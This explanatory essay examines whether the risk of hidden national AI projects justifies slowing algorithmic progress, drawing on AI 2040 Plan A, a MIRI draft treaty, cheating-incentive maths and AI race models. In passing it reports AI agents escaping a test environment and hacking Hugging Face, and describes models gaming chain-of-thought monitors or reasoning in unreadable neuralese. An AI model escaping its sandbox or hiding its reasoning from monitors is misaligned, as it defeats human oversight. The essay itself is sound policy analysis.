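# Hidden AI projects and the case for slowing algorithmic progress for years

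## The question and the plans that raise it

Proposals to slow AI development usually centre on an agreement between the United States and China. They aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task, until people know how to build it without losing control of it. Suppose the two governments sign such an agreement, stop training more capable systems, and let each other's inspectors into their large data centres. Each government could then monitor every data centre the other had listed, but would still worry about any left off the list.

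A hidden project, which many sources call a "covert project", is an AI programme that a state conceals from the other parties to an agreement. Detection pessimism is the belief that inspectors and spies would probably not find one in time to stop it. Some people conclude from this belief that governments should hold back improvements in AI algorithms everywhere for years, so that a secret laboratory has less to work with. That conclusion is open to dispute because slower progress has drawbacks for the honest parties too, and there may be other ways to contain a secret laboratory or to live with one.

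The most detailed recent plan to address this problem is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence by a decade.

### Chips and ideas

AI systems become more capable through increases in compute and through algorithmic progress. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and it depends mainly on the number and quality of their chips. Forecasters count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing performance of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the same group's earlier scenario, converts all other AI chips into that unit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents.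 Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods, training recipes and data that yield more capability from the same compute.

Effective computing power is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold half a percent of that world stock. If training methods became ten times as efficient and the site's staff learned of them, the same chips could do what a million did under the old methods.

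Governments can count AI chips because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, only a few companies design them, only a few factories make them, and most of the finished chips sit in data centres the size of small cities that use the output of entire power plants. Governments can trace many of the rest through customer records. They cannot track ideas this way, because a method fits into a paper or an engineer's memory, and no inspector can establish that a foreign laboratory has not learned it. A critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan gave the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google's researchers published it, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it.

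Because algorithmic progress multiplies what computing power can do, and nobody can count it, it weakens controls based on counting hardware. Astral Codex Ten argues that if a dangerous system that needs a city-sized data centre today later needs only university-grade hardware, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and an agreement between parties who distrust each other would become impossible.

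### Two ways to be pessimistic

Detection pessimism can mean either of two beliefs. People often run them together, though they call for different remedies.

One worry is about the start of an agreement, when each state declares its chips. A state that intends to cheat keeps some off the list, and pessimists about diversion expect auditors to miss them. One can try to estimate how many would be missed. The Plan A team thinks it could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves a small percentage but still a large number untraced.

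The other belief, held by pessimists about discovery, is that a hidden project that already has its chips will stay hidden however long the agreement lasts. They believe this even though the project needs electricity, buildings, engineers who have to explain their absence and, in time, replacement chips, each of which gives a spy or a defector a chance to expose it.

Someone can hold the first belief without the second. They may grant that several hundred thousand chips could vanish in the opening months but expect intelligence services to find them within a few years, so that the danger peaks early and fades. This happens in the Plan A scenario, where lie detectors and new monitoring techniques have improved so much by 2040 that the governments are very confident no hidden project exists. Someone who holds both beliefs expects the danger to keep growing, because the secret laboratory goes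 on learning for as long as the agreement lasts. Missed chips alone might justify holding back algorithmic progress for a year or two, but justifying a decade requires accepting at least part of the second belief too.

### Plan A and its stages

Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI systems. In its scenario, companies racing at full speed would have reached superintelligence in 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, dates the turning point to 2029, when a new administration picks one of five courses after a presidential election largely about AI.

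Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, described the five plans in an interview with Lawfare in August 2026. Under Plan D, American companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, they slow down by a few months at most, because the United States wants to keep its lead over China. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, and Kokotajlo put the American one at about six months. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage and even military strikes. Plan S shuts development down. Plan A is a deal with China for a "verified slowdown". Like the negotiated forms of Plan S, it depends on China keeping its word.

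According to the unofficial *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan opens with a halt in which each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world stops new training runs. Existing systems can keep serving customers. Inspectors can tell training from serving because training requires chips to exchange far more data with one another. Kokotajlo explained that capping the bandwidth between chips therefore makes a data centre extremely inefficient for training. During the halt, governments also install verification systems so that each party can check that the others are keeping the agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology should take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions. The halt falls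 around 2030, since the administration makes its choice in 2029 and training resumes in the early 2030s.

A slowdown follows, in which progress continues at a deliberately reduced rate. Companies resume training stronger systems in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Most of the growth comes from adding compute, while regulators hold back algorithmic progress. Hidden projects are one of the main reasons for this choice, because a better algorithm may well leak to a secret laboratory, while new chips in a monitored data centre would not help it.

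That preference is in tension with another of the plan's rules, total research transparency, under which companies publish their training methods and algorithms but keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) secret. Kokotajlo supports the rule mainly because it would let outsiders judge whether a company's training is safe, and let other companies and countries catch up so that nobody ends up with a monopoly. But a secret laboratory could read the publications too, so the openness is tolerable only while there is little new to publish. This is where the plan depends most on slow algorithmic progress. The weights stay secret partly because a hidden project that obtained them could use them to attempt an intelligence explosion.

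By 2035 the systems match top human professionals in practically every field. The two countries then pause capability increases at a chosen level, which Rodriguez and Cox give as "top-expert-dominating AI". They stop there because, on the path the authors expect without a deal, only two months separate such systems from superintelligence, according to a passage quoted in the short summary. During the pause, huge numbers of these expert-level AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, inside data centres that guards and other AIs watch closely. Astral Codex Ten describes about ten years of this work but dates its end to around 2040, which leaves about five, so the dates are best taken as approximate. If alignment is still unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

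In the scenario, the handover comes around 2040. Governments give AIs they have come to trust the final say over the most dangerous capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, while people keep running day-to-day policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, and the scenario's introduction also dates it to 2040.

Plan A's first stage is the opening halt and the slowdown that follows it, from about 2030 to about 2035. The pause from 2035 is a later stage with a different purpose, which is to gain time for alignment research when very capable systems are already available. An argument for one stage does not necessarily support the other.

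The scenario has the economy roughly doubling every year in the 2030s, and Kokotajlo expects ten or even a hundred times as much compute in the world a couple of years into the deal. News coverage tends to oversimplify this, as when Axios' *First look* (2026) condensed the recommendation to slowing everything down. The growth in compute creates a danger if there is a deal breakdown, in which the agreement collapses or seriously decays and racing resumes. Some arms control precedents are discouraging. START and its successor lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years by Astral Codex Ten's count. Chips that an agreement bars from advancing AI, but that could do so at once if it failed, are called a compute overhang. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, calls this and its software counterpart "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that a hundredfold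 increase in compute would make AI research about ten times faster.

Plan A's solution is to make the new data centres easy to destroy, with both governments holding kill switches for them. A cruder version, for anyone who distrusts kill switches, is for China to build its new data centres in Canada and America to build its own in Mongolia, where the other side's forces could easily reach them.

### What the authors expect to happen

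The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario assumes that the American government chooses well and that other governments behave realistically, which includes trying to cheat. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% probability. According to his Lawfare host, Kokotajlo had recently raised his own estimate from 15% to 18%, after an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

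The argument about hidden projects assumes an agreement that its own designers think will probably never exist. Ryan Greenblatt, one of those designers, agrees that Plan A is unlikely but says, in remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, that partial or lower-quality versions would still do good. The argument therefore matters even if Plan A is never adopted, because any of those versions would face the same question about secret laboratories, probably with weaker inspections.

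### Stricter beginnings

Other staged plans start with tighter restrictions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, while people kept access to today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could continue without the risks that prompted it, with no return to growth scheduled for the early 2030s. Limits on research are central to the agreement, so it would restrict work on algorithms as well as chips.

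A Narrow Path, a plan that Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in 2024, begins with a phase of national laws and new institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Its second phase consists of international arrangements to keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. Unlike Plan A, neither plan aims to reach the level of top human experts within about five years.

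Plan A expresses some sympathy for this approach. It says the best versions of Plan S would first stop making the most advanced systems more capable and then, after several years of thought, resume on a safer path. But it argues that even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. Whether a long first stage is safer than a short one therefore depends partly on how long agreements last and on what a hidden project could achieve in the meantime.

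There are three positions on what to do about a hidden AI project. Plan A would slow algorithmic progress, so that a secret laboratory with few chips has little to copy and advances slowly. Opponents of any pause reply that a country unable to monitor its rival should not stop, because only the side that kept its word would stop. Others, including several participants in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, would restrict hardware but not algorithms, arguing that governments control chips and factories much better than they control ideas.

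## The case for slowing algorithms because rivals may be hiding

The argument for slowing algorithms does not require proof that a rival is cheating. A real chance of it is enough. In its strongest form the argument has five steps:

1. Some hidden project may survive whatever inspections an agreement provides.
2. That project has few chips compared with the monitored data centres.
3. Algorithms that other people publish, or that its spies steal, raise what those chips can do.
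4. Slower algorithmic progress everywhere else therefore keeps the project weak for longer.
5. People can use the time gained to make AI safer.

The claims about survival, chips and borrowed algorithms are empirical, but the evidence for them is uneven. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare, close to the Plan A team's 98.5%. On either estimate, the remaining compute is small compared with the monitored total.

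Unaccounted-for chips would not by themselves mean that anyone was running a hidden project. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that either great power would start one, since governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would be too frightened to build the AI in secret. Another replied that governments that think AI very dangerous will agree on a stricter limit, but each will still gain by going somewhat above it. The first answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. Neither had evidence about what governments would do, but the case for slowing algorithms doesn't depend on settling the question, because even a modest probability of a hidden project would be worth guarding against.

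Better data exists on how much borrowed algorithms help. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold every year. The smallest cluster of chips that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would easily find a data centre of that size, are unsure about one with 1,000 chips, and expect real difficulty below 100. At the historical rate, the requirement would drop from 100,000 chips to 100 in a little over six years. If governments halved the pace, so that the requirement fell threefold every two years, the same drop would take about twelve and a half years.

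*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, distinguishes two effects of gains in compute efficiency. An access effect lets more actors train a model of a given performance, and a performance effect raises the performance each actor can reach. In an open market, leaders can therefore move ahead while followers catch up. Under a capability ceiling, monitored companies must stay below the limit however good their methods become, while a hidden laboratory that ignores it keeps the whole gain.

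Some algorithmic improvements would do little for a small site. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses a 2022 correction to the rule developers used for scaling up their models. Finding the error took a series of training runs too large for any hidden laboratory to have carried out. Anyone could read the published correction, but it made little difference until training runs became very large. Other improvements carry over better to small sites. The same essay credits mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, with roughly a twofold efficiency improvement, or perhaps threefold in its best version.

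The case for slowing algorithmic progress is inferred from the claim that hidden projects borrow algorithms, and it holds only if those projects depend on other people's ideas. A team that could discover everything for itself would lose nothing if the rest of the world slowed down. The inference also depends on governments being able to slow algorithmic progress at all, which is a separate dispute.

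The last step, that people can use the time for safety, is partly an empirical claim and partly a value judgement. Extra years of research make AI safer only if the results carry over to later systems. If the world had paused for safety research before the transformer was invented, most of the findings might not have applied to transformers. Honest countries would also give up benefits such as earlier cures for disease, and whether the extra years are worth that loss is a question of values that measurement can't settle.

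### Growth through compute

Plan A's designers accept all five steps. Their first reason for growing through compute is that methods leak and guarded chips do not.

The second reason is that growth keeps the open projects ahead. If they stood still, a hidden team could eventually pass them, even with modest resources. In the discussion, one of the plan's authors described a case where a state has hidden 100,000 chips, the rest of the world has given up advanced AI, and negotiations over how to restart continue until 2040. By then the secret team has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The author thought the same 100,000 chips would give the state little strategic advantage under Plan A, because the monitored projects would be far ahead.

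Under the plan, regulators would steer companies towards algorithmic improvements that are hard to transfer to other projects, such as huge libraries of training exercises or software built around one kind of hardware. They would do more to discourage new network designs and better optimisation methods, which leak easily. Tom Davidson proposes similar measures, along with better information security, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He regards them as a partial remedy.

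The plan's rough guess is that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under total research transparency, compared with about 14% if researchers and auditors lived sealed inside the data centres. The plan still favours transparency, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater worry than hidden projects and that public scrutiny is the best protection against bad regulation. Someone more worried about hidden projects could accept the rest of the argument and still reject transparency.

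The authors had also hoped that openness would slow research, since a company has less reason to look for a better algorithm if its competitors can copy it the same day. A podcast host argued the opposite to one of them, saying that researchers like to publish and that the freedom to do so might attract them to the work. According to the AI Futures Project discussion, the author found this compelling and said that regulation would have to do most of the slowing.

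### The safety tax

The third reason for growing through compute is that it lets developers use safer methods of building or running an AI despite the safety tax, which is the extra computing power or lost performance they accept in return for safety.

The plan's main example concerns how AI systems reason. Today's models work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People and other AIs can read this text and may catch a model planning to cheat on a test or mislead its user. But the model has to put each step into words before it can go on to the next. Developers could instead let it pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next, a kind of reasoning that researchers call neuralese. Those numbers can carry far more information than a word, so neuralese could make models more capable on the same chips,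 but nobody can read it.

In a race, every company has a reason to investigate neuralese, if only because a competitor might develop it first. But the leading companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they did not use neuralese designs, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 Planned Obsolescence post by Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR.

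Under Plan A, the two governments could ban neuralese, reasoning that humans can't read, and let companies make up the loss with more chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a readable model needs five times as much compute to match a neuralese one. A company that gave up neuralese alone would fall behind its rivals, but if they all gave it up, none would lose its place, and new data centres would supply the extra compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, the pressure towards unreadable reasoning should disappear once companies no longer gain by racing. Cotra adds that total research transparency would make such a ban almost trivial to check, because outsiders, including researchers at competing companies, could see what each developer was doing.

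A hidden project would avoid the safety tax because it could use the efficient method that monitored projects had given up. On the same assumption, monitored projects with thirty times its chips would have only six times its effective computing power. If they then built ten times as many chips, their advantage would rise to sixtyfold. Without that build-out, a country that adopted safe but less efficient methods would narrow its own margin over any hidden laboratory.

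Developers can also make readable reasoning unreliable by accident. If training rewards a model for how its chain of thought looks, the model may learn to write what its monitors like to see. Many companies have said they intend to avoid too much of this pressure, but Planned Obsolescence notes that several have reported training on chains of thought by mistake. A ban on neuralese would also need rules about training.

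Even so, Davidson, a prominent critic of the plan, finds the example persuasive. He objects to the compute overhang that the plan would create, but in his Forethought essay he grants that capability gained through compute is probably safer than capability gained through software, and he calls the benefit of large, readable models over smaller neuralese ones "a big deal". His reservation is that people will eventually have to learn to align neuralese-style systems unless they keep the ban forever. He thinks the ban would give them a safer period to do that work, with help from AIs whose reasoning they can still follow.

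### Prohibiting the research

MIRI's researchers share the worry about leaking algorithms and reach a stricter conclusion. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would also stop capabilities from growing through compute. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by recent standards; DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a group with that many would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

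If governments limited only the size of training runs, AI could still improve through better methods. Scher and colleagues describe three ways this could undo the agreement. First, the steady threefold annual gain would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and they think monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Second, progress can come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of ordinary progress, and another such advance might arrive with little warning. Third, an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's systems, might succeed with far less computing power, which would make the limits on chips ineffective.

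The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions also cover ways of spreading training over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which they would prevent. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

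The ban would stop governments from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing the research it covers. MIRI says these duties would continue to apply to people and companies that went abroad, so a researcher who moved to a country that had not signed the agreement would still risk arrest. Scher and colleagues find a precedent in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private company.

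Slowing algorithmic progress has a clear advantage over Plan A against a hidden project, because the project's staff would find almost nothing new to read or steal. The drawback is that no open project would be pulling ahead of the hidden one. The outcome would then depend on how much a small, isolated team could discover by itself. MIRI concedes that, in the extreme case, research in countries outside the agreement could cancel out the members' advantage in chips, but it expects this to take many years for a state with little computing power.

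### Restricting publication

A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that the spread of knowledge was the real danger and that Plan A did too little about it. The critic warned that researchers might discover and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make an agreement based on counting chips worthless. The critic cited Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects human-level AI to be developed through small experiments with toy models. Byrnes thought that once the new approach was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

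The critic wanted criminal penalties for passing on advanced AI knowledge, and compared them with the controls the United States has kept on sensitive radar technology since the Second World War. Only researchers with a security clearance would have access to the knowledge. Chinese officials and scientists would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that secrecy did not drive China to invest more in its own research. These rules would slow research drastically, which the critic considered most of their benefit.

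One of Plan A's authors answered that restrictions on speech, besides raising the usual objections, would probably damage the public's ability to judge AI risks. He or she was nevertheless open to a harsher version if governments were willing to impose it and could limit the harm. Another participant doubted the danger, estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale and so would not let a small laboratory work without massive computing power. If that is right, a ban on publication would do a lot of harm to guard against an unlikely event. But the estimate comes from past progress, and the critic feared a kind of algorithm that nobody has found yet.

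Another comment in the thread applies particularly to Plan A. If governments suppress algorithmic progress while the number of chips grows, many easy discoveries may be left unmade. A breakthrough would then have a larger effect than if governments had restricted chips and let algorithms advance.

### Secrecy between two governments

One participant raised a sharper objection to the proposal to let each country's officials sit in the other's laboratories. If the laboratories found an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence, the American and Chinese governments would both have it, even if the secrecy rules worked perfectly. Governments can also build larger hidden projects than anyone else, so each could run many superintelligent systems in secret. The participant asked what would then keep the agreement stable.

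The same participant suggested two answers. Both governments might be so convinced of the danger that each refused to run the algorithm, even knowing that the other could run it undetected. That was conceivable, but it would take much more conviction than the original deal had required, when each side could still check on the other. Alternatively, supporters of secrecy might accept that the agreement would fail at that point, but still value secrecy for delaying that failure or for keeping the algorithm from lone criminals.

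The critic's reply was close to the second answer. The critic thought it would be better if only Washington and Beijing had the algorithm, but that there would still be a 95% chance of human extinction within three years. On this view, secrecy was useful because it delayed the discovery, and any delay gave humanity more time to find a way out that nobody could yet foresee.

The concession weakens the proposal as an answer to pessimism about detection. Pessimists chiefly fear a secret project run by a state, and under this scheme the state's own representatives would be present when a discovery was made. Secrecy might keep a dangerous method from small groups and other countries, but the two governments best able to hide a large project would get it first. The remaining hope is that isolated researchers make discoveries more slowly. MIRI's ban would slow discovery more directly by stopping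 the research itself, so neither government would have a new algorithm to hide.

### Slower algorithms and a full pause

Even if all five steps hold, they support only slowing the flow of new methods to hidden laboratories, not halting training in monitored data centres. Governments could do either without the other. If they stopped every large training run but left researchers free to publish, the published research would help a hidden project. They could also freeze methods and let training runs grow, which is close to Plan A's slowdown.

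Supporters of a full halt therefore need another reason. Plan A gives a practical reason for a halt in its opening months, when inspectors need time to install their equipment. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop well short of dangerous capabilities because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will acquire them. Both reasons would apply even if every chip in the world were accounted for.

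The argument also doesn't specify how many years the slowdown should last, and hidden projects are a reason to avoid a very long delay. Astral Codex Ten lists the untraced chips among the risks of going too slowly. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret military programme using them would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so the honest parties should get what they want from the deal before then. Slower algorithms might push that date back, but the secret team would keep working.

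How long a delay should last depends on what people can do with it. One of Plan A's authors thinks that five years of slowdown, with capable AIs helping on safety and companies making large sacrifices for it, might reduce the danger more than ten years with AI kept at a low level of capability. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, chiefly because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They accept that five years might cut the risk substantially compared with today's race but think it might still be too short. They also say leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of keeping the agreement, under which a covert project could still reach superintelligence, against the risk of abandoning it and building superintelligence themselves.

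## The case against pausing when rivals cannot be watched

Other people who doubt inspections conclude that governments should not pause at all. Suppose the United States and China both promise to stop training stronger systems, but neither can see whether the other has stopped. If one keeps its promise and the other secretly continues improving its AI, the one that cheats narrows its rival's lead or extends its own every month. Even if the cheating is discovered, the government that paused cannot recover the lost time.

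Both governments can work this out before they sign. Each then has a reason to cheat if it wants to win, or if it merely fears that the other side is cheating.

### When cheating pays

A government tempted to cheat has to consider how likely the other side is to catch it, and what would happen next. Let p be the chance that the other side finds a hidden project in time to respond. Let G be what the cheat gains if the project stays hidden and L what it loses if the other side finds it, both compared with keeping the agreement. On average, cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pL. It is a losing bet when pL is larger than (1 − p)G, which is the same as

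p > G / (G + L)

If L is three times G, any chance of discovery above 25% deters the cheat. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, and if G is nine times L, it is 90%.

Pessimists about detection put its probability, p, below one half. That alone does not show that a pause must fail, because a 30% chance of discovery would still deter a government that stood to lose three times what it could gain. The case against a pause also requires the prize to be large compared with the punishment. There is some reason to think it is, since a state that reached superintelligence first might be beyond punishment. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) counters that inspections need not be perfect, because the chance of detection that an agreement needs is always below certainty and falls as cooperation becomes more valuable relative to defection. This is right, but the chance needed could still be as high as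 95%.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes verification, which gives each party information about the other, from enforcement, which increases the penalty for cheating. In the inequality, verification raises p and enforcement raises L. Tom Davidson has doubts about enforcement. Plan A would respond to cheating by destroying the cheat's data centres, but a government that did so would lose its own in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which he equates in his Forethought essay with most of the physical economy. Leaders might hesitate for days, which could give the cheat enough time to finish. He tentatively suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strike without human approval.

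*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a milder response, in which the injured government restarts its own development. This is easier to believe because the government would want to restart anyway if recovering its position were worth the cost and risk. The cheat's loss, L, is smaller than it would be from a bombing but more certain.

A government whose rival cheats also needs enough time to restart its own AI development. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares two designs for an agreement by how much a country would gain by breaking it first. If the agreement only verifies compliance, either country can resume racing overnight, but the other can resume just as fast. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a country that has secretly learned to bypass the enforcement may build up a lead while the other is still working out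 how to unlock its own chips.

The time available to catch a cheat can also shrink during a pause. In Gan's worked example, compute doubles every six months even though both countries have frozen capability, so a cheat could reach the frozen frontier faster the longer the pause lasts. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up at the start would need only 5.7 after two years. Catching a cheat in time therefore takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Gan assumed the payoffs, so these dates are illustrations. They still help the opponents of a pause, because they show how an agreement that was sound when signed could become unsound even if both parties kept it.

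### Fear and slow secret projects

Supporters of an agreement reply that a government afraid of losing control of AI has less to gain by building it in secret. In the inequality, suppose L is three times G, and losing control of the secret AI would be twice as bad for the cheat as winning would be good. If the cheat puts the chance of losing control at 20%, its expected gain falls by 60% and the threshold for deterrence drops from 25% to about 12%. If it puts the chance at one in three, the expected gain falls to zero, and the government would have no reason to cheat even without monitoring.

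Fear of AI can also lead a government to speed up. If it believes that its own scientists would be careful and its rival's reckless, the danger gives it a reason to develop the technology first.

The gain, G, also depends on how fast a hidden project can move. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's designers expect a project running on smuggled chips to fall behind the open ones. If such a project had only a one-in-ten chance of winning even when nobody found it, G would be about a tenth of the value of winning. This reply works better for a slowdown than for a full halt, because the open projects make no progress during a halt.

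Without an agreement, there would be an open race in which the rival used all its chips, not only the few it could hide. An honest government could therefore be better off in an agreement that its rival was breaking than in no agreement, provided it kept enough of its own capacity to respond. Opponents of a pause sometimes overlook this because they compare a broken agreement with one that both sides keep.

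### A race that nobody can leave

Racing has its own dangers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of them, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, set at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

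A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If a team trims its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The teams stop trimming when the benefit equals the cost, at

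s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More enmity and more teams both make the race more dangerous. Precautions increase when capability matters more, because skimping then gains a team less.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

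| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, but this becomes the more dangerous arrangement when capability matters more.

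The model's suggestion that rivals are safer when they cannot watch each other does not clearly undermine the case against pausing, because the teams in the model have no agreement to protect. They choose their precautions once, and they cannot stop, inspect one another, steal methods or learn more about safety as they go. Armstrong and colleagues list further simplifications, including that every team feels the same enmity towards every other and that nobody has fuzzy or partial information. They also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

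Secrecy does harm when competitors can choose to go slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slow pace. The model also supports the reply about fear, because a low risk sustains perpetual racing while a high one rules it out. Knowing a rival's position is dangerous for teams already committed to a race, but it allows two cautious parties to stay out of one.

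*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Players took more risks when they fell behind. Governments have far more at stake than players in a laboratory game, and more advisers, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts similar pressure on officials, who might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

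All this weakens the claim that a country protects itself by refusing to pause. In the first case in the table, the winner's AI causes a disaster half the time, and if a country wins by cutting its precautions, that dangerous AI is its own.

### The American lead

American policy documents usually make the case in terms of keeping a lead over China. *2028* (May 2026), by Anthropic, one of the companies competing for that lead, argues that democracies must stay ahead because an authoritarian government could use powerful AI for automated repression and military advantage. It recommends tighter controls on chip exports and measures against distillation, in which Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and then train their own models on them. Anthropic thinks these measures might let the United States and its allies secure a lead of 12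 to 24 months.

The present lead is shorter. In May, Anthropic put it at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Kokotajlo estimated about six months in August. Gan also used six months in November, but took the number from Plan A's designers, so it is not an independent estimate. None of them measured the lead directly, so six months is best read as a shared judgement.

The United States is much further ahead in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. An older Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equated a tenfold American advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. Chinese models are closer behind than that, which Anthropic attributes to distillation, smuggled chips and the use of American chips in foreign data centres.

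Anthropic also says a comfortable lead would help safety, because companies and governments in a close race feel pressure to skip precautions. The race model partly supports this. When every team knows every other team's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its margin over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, so doubling the margin alone would double safety. But holding China back could also increase enmity, and if enmity doubled along with the margin, safety would not change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks China is most likely to engage productively when America is far ahead.

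### Stopping alone and stopping together

A country that pauses alone loses its lead. *Pause For Thought* describes the objection that if America pauses and China does not, America will end the pause where it began, and China will have caught up.

Catching up might take longer than the size of the lead suggests. Gan's model divides a follower's progress into its own research and what it copies from the leader. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it yields less as the gap shrinks. In the model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. The six- and 12-month figures come from Plan A's designers, and Gan set the rate of copying to fit them. If those figures are right, the model implies that about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. A halt by the leader would slow the follower sharply, but only for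 a while.

Partial restraint by one country can also backfire. Gan tested rules that slow the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high. The rules made the leader's own AI less likely to cause a catastrophe but raised the risk for the world, because they delayed the leader late in the process and let a racing follower catch up at a high level of capability.

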